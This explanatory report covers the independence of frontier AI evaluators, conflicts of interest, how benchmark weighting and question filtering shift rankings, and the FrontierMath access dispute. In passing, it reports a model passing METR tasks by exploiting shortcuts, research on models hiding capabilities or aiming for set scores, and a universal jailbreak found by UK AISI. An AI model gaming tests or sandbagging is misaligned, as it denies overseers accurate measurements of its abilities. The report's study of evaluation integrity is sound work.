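# The Independence and Incentives of Those Who Design, Run and Judge Tests of Frontier AI Systems

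## Who tests frontier AI systems, and what independence means

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A handful of companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers test these systems before and after release, typically by giving a model questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in biology or hacking. Others look for misbehaviour such as lying, or check the company's safety procedures. A developer may add safeguards or postpone a release because of the results. Customers and governments also rely on the results, though most cannot repeat the tests.

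An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system and reports the result. A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor an organisation the developer owns or controls, but it may still depend on the developer for money, access to the model or future contracts.

### One test from start to finish

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for abilities that someone could misuse. OpenAI then released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* contains enough information to work out who did what.

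SecureBio wrote the tasks. Four of its tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A public ranking of models by such scores is called a leaderboard. One of the four benchmarks, World Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points above OpenAI's previous flagship. SecureBio also set longer tasks, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it.

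SecureBio also ran the model, though OpenAI had a larger part in this step. OpenAI supplied the unreleased versions, with filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. SecureBio took its main results from a version that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", something only OpenAI could know. OpenAI also advised SecureBio on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. SecureBio ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's own harness. A harness is the software around a model during a test: its instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked evaluators testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex (*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, 2026).

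That request has a decent technical justification, because a poor setup hides a model's ability. OpenAI points to a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. But the request also means that the company had a say in how its own model was tested.

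A judge, who may be a person or an AI model, decides whether an answer is right or which of two answers is better. For World Class Bio, SecureBio grades free-text answers against a list of things each must and must not contain. Its own staff judge the open-ended conversations. In the test of the previous model, GPT-5.5, three in-house experts spent a total of about 22 hours talking to it. The judge's decisions can change a result substantially. METR, a nonprofit, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured in human working time. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

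SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of a test and takes nothing from others. OpenAI offers payment to every outside assessor, in cash or in free use of its models, and some decline it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

Finally, SecureBio published its own report. OpenAI also publishes summaries of outside tests in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. So SecureBio wrote the tasks, ran them, judged the answers and published the results, while OpenAI controlled the model and alone decided whether to release it.

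After the limited release, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio published this poor result even though it depended on OpenAI for access, which is some evidence of its independence. It also thanked OpenAI and looked forward to "further engagement with frontier model firms". This is ordinary courtesy, but it also reflects SecureBio's dependence on these firms, since it can't run another pre-release test without another invitation.

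### Who the evaluators are

The most common evaluator of a frontier AI system is its developer. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that the company's then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the scale, gathered the evidence and decided that Astra had reached this level.

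A developer can also bring in an outside firm. Anthropic announced in mid-September 2026 that the consultancy Accenture would work as an embedded evaluator, an outsider with access like an employee's. Accenture already had a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

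Other outsiders take no payment from the developer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) audited Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that when someone asked whether DeepMind had paid, AVERI's Miles Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier developers and their executives.

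Governments also test frontier AI systems. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats safeguards across many prompts. The state pays for this work, so UK AISI doesn't need fees from developers. However, OpenAI says it provided the malicious requests on which the jailbreak worked, so the developer still supplied part of the test.

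### Independence comes in several kinds

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. It might take no money from the developer but still need the developer's permission to publish. It therefore helps to consider each kind of independence separately.

Financial independence depends on what the evaluator receives and on what terms. The most obvious conflict of interest is a fee that rises with a good verdict, which both OpenAI and SecureBio rule out. A flat fee can also create a conflict because, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an organisation that relies on continuing demand from AI companies has a reason to keep its customers happy. Declining the fee doesn't fully remove this incentive, since evaluators also highly value access to unreleased models.

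Organisational independence concerns an evaluator's ownership, governance and other business. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published by AI Evaluator Forum in September 2026, calls for embedded evaluators that are not owned or governed by frontier AI companies, do no other significant commercial business with them, and receive no reward that depends on the findings. The Forum is an association of third-party evaluators that also wrote AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent testing. Accenture's role at Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the condition on other business, unless the parties consider that business insignificant.

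Personal independence concerns an individual's shareholdings, friendships, former employers and hoped-for jobs. An evaluator may have no financial conflict as an organization while its staff hold stock in the company they are testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many frontier AI experts hold such equity. It recommends that lead auditors own none in the company under audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. A stricter rule would leave too few eligible people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a blanket ban on anyone with past connections to a frontier developer and rejects it as probably both impractical and undesirable.

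Independence of method means that the evaluator chooses the tasks, the harness, the judges and where to look. SecureBio took OpenAI's elicitation advice but kept the final say on its methods. The terms were more restrictive for a larger exercise in November 2026, for which OpenAI named four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and Transluce, to assess its internal models and safeguards. OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo may speak to, and Transluce may use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has pre-approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under such terms, an evaluator can ask any question but can seek answers only from the people and material that the developer allows.

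Freedom to publish is probably the easiest kind of independence to overlook, because readers cannot see what a report leaves out. In 2025 OpenAI released illustrative excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The excerpts require assessors to submit research publications for "review and approval in writing", and they define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and any work the assessor produced by using them. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic serán investigados por prácticas internas de privacidad y seguridad* (2026), an account of a Reuters investigation, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full content of outside reports and said its usual practice was to remove confidential information. If the 2025 definition still applies, that distinction matters less than it seems, because the findings of a pre-release test are confidential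 under that definition. OpenAI may use its approval power sparingly, or give some evaluators better terms.

Infobae also reports that, according to Anthropic, evaluators the company has already worked with control their own conclusions and publication, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators until they have gained experience with its models. Some evaluators limit what developers can remove from reports. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal but does not let them hide poor performance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that the redacted material contained nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers still have to take METR's word for this, but the statement is on the record.

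### Conflicts of interest, and which way they pull

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result over another, whether or not the evaluator acts on that reason. Having one does not mean the evaluator is dishonest, and its report may well be accurate.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), by the critic Joe Bak-Coleman, presents a deliberately absurd hypothetical. A man named Andy co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an organisation that evaluates AI. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. Midway through a test of the company, the sister offers Andy a job at four times his salary. Andy worries that he will lose the job offer and any future invitation to test if his report is lukewarm, so he decides to write a favourable one. He had a conflict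 of interest before he made that decision, and would have had one even if he had written a harsh report.

The Mother Jones article on OpenAI's assessors, for example, ends by disclosing that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The lawsuit doesn't make the article wrong about the terms of access, but it gives readers reason to check those terms against the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

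*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also considers political and ideological conflicts of interest, which are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. An organisation whose founders want to warn the public about AI might, for instance, prefer an alarming result to a dull one. The paper calls for research on how conflicts affect AI evaluators' judgement, building on older studies of auditors and other professionals. So far, much of the argument about AI evaluators relies on analogy with those professions.

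The result a developer prefers depends on the test. It wants a high score in a ranking of capabilities, because high scores help sell the model. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* advertises 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer usually has reason to want a low score. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, their safety frameworks require further safeguards and risk assessment when a model crosses a danger threshold. These measures cost money and can delay a release. The developer also wants tests for misbehaviour to find less of it.

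Someone who wants a high score has a motive to tune the harness and allow many attempts, while someone who wants a low score need only try less hard, without falsifying anything. Scores can also be manipulated more deliberately. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which models, after suitable prompting or training, hid specific capabilities or aimed for particular scores.

OpenAI had reasons both to play up and to play down Astra's hacking ability. Its launch page presents that ability as an achievement, while its safety announcement gives it as the reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI gave Astra the worst cyber-risk rating it had ever assigned, so developers don't always lean towards low ratings. Perhaps the evidence ruled out a milder rating, or perhaps an alarming one has some commercial benefit when customers are paying for capability. Either way, the incentive to rate risk low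 is only one of the pressures on the result.

### Why outsiders test, and why developers still do most of it

The main argument for outside testing is that a company that tests itself has nobody to contradict it. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the government's UK AISI, also supports outside testing, because an outsider can check a company's claims and choose for itself which risks to examine. But the institute considers the science too young for any evaluator to certify a system as safe.

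Developers answer that outsiders can complement their internal tests but cannot replace them. The Frontier Model Forum cites its members' deep knowledge of their own systems, the scarcity of qualified outsiders, and the need to protect sensitive material such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The strongest example is gpt-oss, a set of OpenAI models that anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them, OpenAI retrained them itself for biology and hacking. It then asked outsiders to review the methods and results rather than repeat the work, arguing that few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure and technical expertise. That argument seems right for an experiment on this scale. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to the outsiders' comments and gave reasons for the suggestions it turned down.

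Access is a weaker argument, because the developer decides how much to give. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR. UK AISI allows one to two weeks for even its lightest tier of automated testing, including time to check and report the results. Developers can give more access when they want to. For the METR risk report of early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

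## How the choice and weighting of tasks changes a ranking

An evaluator that takes no money from developers and can publish freely still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Those choices can determine which model comes first, even when every individual score is accurate.

Take two models tested on coding, maths and writing:

| | Coding | Maths | Writing | Average, equal weights | Average, coding counted twice |
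|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | 66 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

With equal weights, B wins narrowly. A pulls ahead once coding counts more than 1.1 times as much as each of the other tasks, and wins by more than two points if coding counts twice as much. A designer could defend either ranking, since many customers buy models mainly to write code.

The designer can get the same result without changing the weights. Adding a second coding benchmark with the same scores effectively counts coding twice. Dropping maths puts A ahead by 75 to 68. Ranking models by the number of tasks on which they score highest also puts A first, with two out of three.

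### How often real rankings change

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) used real scores to show that the choice of tasks can change a ranking. The researchers recomputed the average scores of about 55 language models for every possible selection of four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The 70 selections produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, which probably made their order easier to change.

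*BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for a suite of six benchmarks covering 4,576 models. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 models ranked first at least once. Some draws gave one benchmark most of the weight, which few designers would do, but the top model still changed 19% of the time when the weights stayed closer to equal. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

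In *BenchScope*, the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than their weighting did. Two of the six benchmarks provide much the same information, so an equal-weight average effectively counts it twice. When *BenchScope* reduced the suite to three benchmarks chosen for their independence from each other, only five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten.

Some rankings change much less when the weights change. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested how well models add logging statements to software. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept first and second place under all 512 alternative weightings, although lower-ranked models swapped places. This was a weaker test than random weighting, because the alternatives kept the score's components in the same order of importance. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how models adjust their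 register to a prompt, the same four models led under every rule for combining scores, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

How much a ranking changes also depends on how much the weighting changes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ranks 37 models on how well they imitate survey respondents, using a score with five components. Switching from the default weights to equal ones barely altered the ranking (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order). Using only two of the components reduced the correlation to 0.50.

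Modest reweighting mostly reorders models that were already close, as those at the top of a leaderboard often are. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and placed 13 of 173 models in the leading tier after allowing for statistical noise. A small change in weights could plausibly put a different model from that tier first.

The mix of prompts in a test can also act as hidden weights. If half the prompts concern web design, web design accounts for half the score. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) compared models' overall win rates with their win rates in separate categories of prompts. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three made the top five in one category. The overall ranking would have misled a customer whose work was mostly in that category.

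### Why no formula solves the problem

Averaging scores treats a five-point gain in maths as equal to a five-point gain in writing, though one may be far harder to achieve. Some leaderboards therefore ignore the size of the gaps and use only the order of the models on each task. A common method is the mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

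Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. They then apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about elections. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only the order on each task can meet all of these conditions:

- If every task puts one model above another, the final ranking does too.
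- No single task always dictates the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The rule works for every possible pattern of task rankings.

The mean win rate breaks the third condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models, P, Q and R, compete on nine tasks. On four tasks the order is P, Q, R; on three it is Q, R, P; and on two it is R, P, Q. Across all nine tasks, P and Q have 10 head-to-head wins each and R has 7. A fourth model, S, is then added, which loses to Q on all nine tasks but beats P on three. Q gains nine wins and P gains six, so Q now leads P by 19 to 16, even though their order relative to each other is unchanged on every task.

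S resembles a slightly worse version of Q. Under this rule, a developer could therefore help its best model by also entering a weaker version of it, even if it did so for innocent reasons.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models by combining accuracy, speed and answer length on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. In 44 of the subjects, adding one model to a group of 15 flipped the order of models already in the group. Ranking by majority vote can also leave no consistent winner. In the formal logic subject, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

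Some benchmarks can avoid the problem Arrow's theorem describes, because real measures don't produce every possible pattern of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* identifies structures under which majority voting gives a consistent and stable order. One is "single-peaked" rankings, in which the models can be placed on a single line so that each measure ranks them lower the further they lie, in either direction, from that measure's peak. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested, 1,426 (about 41%) had this structure in all 57 subjects.

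The theorem also does not apply to averages, which use the size of the gaps between models' scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how much a ranking based on averages could change. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. Mathematically, this is the same as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of these changes across tasks that altered the overall ranking most.

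One study reweighted the six tasks that the Open LLM Leaderboard then averaged, keeping every task's weight at no less than half of the largest. Even so, among the top 100 models, one model moved 45% of the way across the ranking and 13% of all pairs of models swapped order. These figures show what a designer could do by looking for a disruptive weighting, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary choice would change the ranking this much.

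In the same experiments, the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more pairs the search could reverse (a correlation of 0.96). This is partly arithmetic, because no weighting could change the order if every task ranked the models identically. People add varied tasks to make a benchmark more representative, but that variety also gives the designer more influence over which models rank highest.

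Formulas also differ in the kind of model they reward. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) added a hypothetical model that came sixth on every dataset to TabArena, a leaderboard for systems that make predictions from tables of data. The model could still finish first overall on average rank because its rivals' results were less consistent. A buyer who needs the best model for one job would want a different ranking.

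The mean win rate has the important advantage of being harder to game by training on the test than a simple average or the median score. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training for it to top a leaderboard. On a suite of 24 tasks, the median model needed 22 under the mean win rate, 13 under a simple average and 12 under the median score. But a developer can disturb a ranking based on the mean win rate by entering extra models, so a designer has to decide which kind of manipulation is the bigger worry.

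### Filtering questions against a model

A designer can change a ranking before anyone assigns weights, by deciding which questions to keep. Makers of hard benchmarks often try candidate questions on existing models and discard the ones those models answer correctly. This keeps the test from being too easy, but it disadvantages the models used for filtering.

Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the designer keeps only the 300 that A got wrong. A will score near zero on the finished test, though it may get a few questions right because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B will score about 70%, so the test will show a gap of about 70 points between two models that did equally well on the full set.

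Correlated errors shrink this gap. If B also failed 240 of the 300 questions that A failed, it would score 20% on them. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, B's expected score is 70% × (1 − ρ). At a correlation of 1, the models fail the same questions and both score zero.

Models share many failures, at least in tests of vision and spatial reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 16% of 2,876 visual questions on each of three attempts. Among tasks that five or more models failed in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. On one question in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), six of the nine wrong answers were identical. Some of this overlap reflects hard questions, but any overlap, whatever its cause, spreads a filter's penalty to models that took no part in the filtering. Models from the same company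 probably share more failures than most, so a filter may also penalise successors to the model used for filtering.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, used a strict version of this method. Its makers automatically rejected any question that their chosen models could answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the models could not answer about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, and experts and the research team cut these to 2,500. The best model at launch in January 2025, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. By February 2026, a Google model had reached 48.4%.

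The low scores at launch were therefore partly due to the filter. The article also reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but the comparison is uneven because nobody removed the questions that human experts could answer.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tests how reliably models handle problems that most people find simple, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, released on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts in families of four, each family built around one original question.

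An original question qualified only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four attempts: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Google's team also required that the question be easy for people and that a failure look absurd.

Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and GPT-6.2 Sol second, ahead of Google's own Gemini 4 Neon in third. Astra succeeded on every repeated attempt in 92.4% of the question families.

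The filter may have helped OpenAI slightly. Google and Anthropic each had two models in the panel and OpenAI had one, so there were more chances to select questions that exposed weaknesses in Google's and Anthropic's models. The effect on the final ranking depends on how many questions each model contributed and how many of its weaknesses its successors inherited. It was probably much smaller than in the A and B example, because a question needed only one error from one model to pass the filter and the leading contestants were newer than the panel models.

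The scoring rule had a far larger effect. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from the three companies. All of them scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed every time. Almost the entire difference came from Google's decision to measure consistency. Consistency is sensible to measure if a company wants to leave a model running unattended, but it matters less to someone who checks each answer.

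### When developers and data vendors make the test

A developer that writes a benchmark tends to include the work it considers important, which is often the work it trains its models to do. This could favor its models even if it doesn't intend to rig the benchmark. Filtering out tasks that its own models can already do puts them at a disadvantage, at least at first, but it also leaves the developer's next model plenty of room to show progress, which is useful at a launch.

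OpenAI's benchmarks have sometimes ranked its own model first and sometimes a rival's. When the company introduced GDPval, a test of professional work, in 2025, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from the same year, OpenAI's o3 led. GDPval and Humanity's First Exam are two cases in which a benchmark's maker published results that ranked a rival first.

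These cases are evidence against crude favouritism, but they don't show how much a developer gains from being ranked on its own tests. A biased test might move its maker's model from sixth place to third without making it the winner, and o3 might have led on any fair medical test. Measuring the gain would require comparing a developer's rank on its own benchmarks with its rank on outsiders' tests of the same skills, using the same models and conditions. It would also require many benchmarks, because a single developer's strengths vary so much from task to task.

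Firms that sell training data to developers have a different interest. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, lists one of these firms, Scale AI, as an author alongside the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Scale AI also publishes its own ranking of models on the exam. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, ranks models on professional tasks.

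Neither Scale AI nor Mercor is known for a frontier model of its own, so the simplest bias, favouring one's own model, doesn't arise. But both sell training data, and a benchmark on which every model does badly makes better data seem necessary. A vendor may also know most about the kinds of task its customers have already paid for, and a test built from such tasks would favour those customers. These are reasons to examine how a vendor selected its questions, but they don't show that either firm has tilted a ranking.

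### Making the choices harder to abuse

Fixing the tasks, weights and formula before testing prevents a designer from trying several combinations and keeping the one that produces the preferred winner. This protection is limited because designers usually know how earlier models performed and can guess which weights will favor those models' successors. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) goes further by assigning weights based on descriptions of the benchmarks, to keep a group of related tests from having too much combined influence, but someone still has to choose which benchmarks to describe.

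Publishing the results for each question lets readers test other weights. *Who Defines "Best"?* proposes rankings that users can adjust to their priorities, and *Plausible but Not Valid* puts its weights in a settings file that anyone can change. Developers will no doubt advertise whichever weighting favors their models, but readers can at least check how much a ranking depends on the weights.

Publishing the questions risks contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers end up in a model's training data. Google released only about a fifth of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam for inspection. A benchmark maker could keep the text private but list which numbered questions each model got right. Readers could then recalculate the ranking, though they couldn't judge whether the questions were any good.

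Judging the questions requires outside experts, and it matters most after a benchmark has been filtered to keep questions that models fail. If an official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the faulty question. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined questions that GPT-5.6 Sol persistently missed. On CMT-Benchmark, they traced 30 of 32 apparent errors to the benchmark and two to the model. Re-grading raised the highest accuracy on that benchmark from 61.5% to 84.2%.

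Finally, a leaderboard can show which differences are too small to trust. The top scorer in a large field has usually been lucky as well as able, and *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that luck inflates first-place scores by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. It recommends publishing a range of plausible ranks for each model. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a model's rank is one plus the number of models that score higher after allowing for statistical error, so several models can share first place. Under that rule, model B's 0.3-point lead over model A would count as a tie unless the test had about 300,000 questions.

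## Who owns the test and who sees it first

Hard questions written by experts are expensive, and the companies best able to pay for them are often those whose models will be tested. A company that commissions a benchmark may own the questions, read them before its rivals and control who else gets a copy. OpenAI had all three advantages with FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks on Astra's launch page.

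### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Most believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath in a test OpenAI ran itself. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. This was the first public sign of OpenAI's involvement, but it didn't indicate that OpenAI had the problems. The following month, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), Carina Hong, a mathematics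 student at Stanford, said that six major contributors hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had the statements and solutions for all but a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. A holdout set is a group of test items kept from developers to check whether scores on the other items can be trusted. Epoch could test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

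Epoch's accounts of what it could have disclosed don't quite match. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, first blamed the contract for Epoch's silence and said Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open, especially with the mathematicians. The later clarification says Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, asked before the November launch, and got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. But it also says nothing in the agreement stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, so Epoch could have told the mathematicians more than it did.

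Besiroglu's first account described a separate holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch therefore could not have used it to check o3's score before OpenAI published it. Glazer believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until they had tested o3 on the holdout problems.

OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This assurance is broader than its verbal agreement with Epoch, which covered only training. Outsiders cannot confirm OpenAI's statement. The short time between the benchmark's launch and o3's announcement makes it more plausible, although OpenAI may have received some problems before the launch.

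### What Epoch changed

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's position as the only AI company with access to FrontierMath had "diminished confidence" in its results on the benchmark. He also said Epoch had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they explicitly asked. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them and name the funders at release.

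Epoch applied this policy to *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work with a grant. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions and commits to offering it uniformly and never exclusively. OpenAI is a customer, but it can't buy the position it had with the original FrontierMath.

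The promise did not change the old arrangement. OpenAI also has exclusive access to much of Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch added in 2025. Epoch now discloses this prominently, including on the page for the current version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Epoch released that version in June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a partner in the audit, so the company that owned the original problems also took part in correcting them. The results give little reason to suspect that this helped OpenAI. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the ranking of models stayed similar and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic did not have the early access that OpenAI had.

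### How early sight helps without training on the test

The obvious way to cheat is to train a model on the test questions and answers. A developer that promises not to do this can still benefit from access to the test in several other ways.

A developer with access to the test can use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it has ten versions, each of which would solve 25% of FrontierMath-style problems in the long run. On any particular 250 problems, a version's score will typically be off by about 2.7 points through luck. If each version's luck is independent of the others', the best of the ten will score about 29%. If the developer releases that version, its published score will be about four points too high, even though nobody trained on the problems. In practice the gain from luck would probably be smaller, because versions of one model tend to succeed on the same questions.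 But if some versions really are better at this kind of mathematics, the developer can identify them whenever it likes, while its rivals have to wait for Epoch to test theirs.

The developer can also use the test to compare training methods. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* gives the example of a process reward model, an AI model that scores each step of a solution and can guide another model's training. A developer could use FrontierMath's problems to find the process reward model that works best, then train only on other material. It would keep its promise not to train on the problems and still get much of the benefit.

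A developer can also benefit from just reading the questions. If many of them concern one branch of number theory, the developer can commission thousands of new practice problems in that branch. The model's higher score then reflects real learning, but a reader who takes it as a measure of general mathematical ability will overestimate the model.

Finally, a developer that knows the answer format in advance can train its model to follow it. A model taking FrontierMath must submit a Python function called "answer" that takes no inputs, contains no comments and finishes within 30 seconds. A model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong may score nothing. The advantage of knowing the format early has mostly gone, because Epoch now publishes its instructions to the model and a dozen sample problems.

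### What a holdout set can detect

If a model has memorised the visible problems, it should do worse on hidden ones of the same difficulty. An evaluator can therefore compare the two scores, but both contain luck, and a small hidden set contains a lot of it. If the model solves a share *p* of the problems, and there are *n*₁ visible and *n*₂ hidden problems, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is approximately

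√[ *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

FrontierMath's original plan was for roughly 250 visible and 50 hidden problems. If a model solved 25% of each set, roughly o3's announced score, the standard error of the gap between its two scores would be 6.7 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap is distinguishable from chance only if it is at least about twice the standard error, or roughly 13 points here. If early access added 10 points to the visible score, the check would detect it only about a third of the time. It would almost never detect the four points gained by choosing the luckiest of ten versions.

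Even if half of the 300 problems were hidden, a gap of less than about 10 points between scores on the hidden and visible halves would be indistinguishable from chance. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,150 problems, half of them hidden, which few evaluators could afford.

By 2026 Epoch was withholding the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and both statements and solutions for 20 of the 48 in Tier 4, according to *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It has published these comparisons for OpenAI's models, including GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* and GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

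| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (in either of two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

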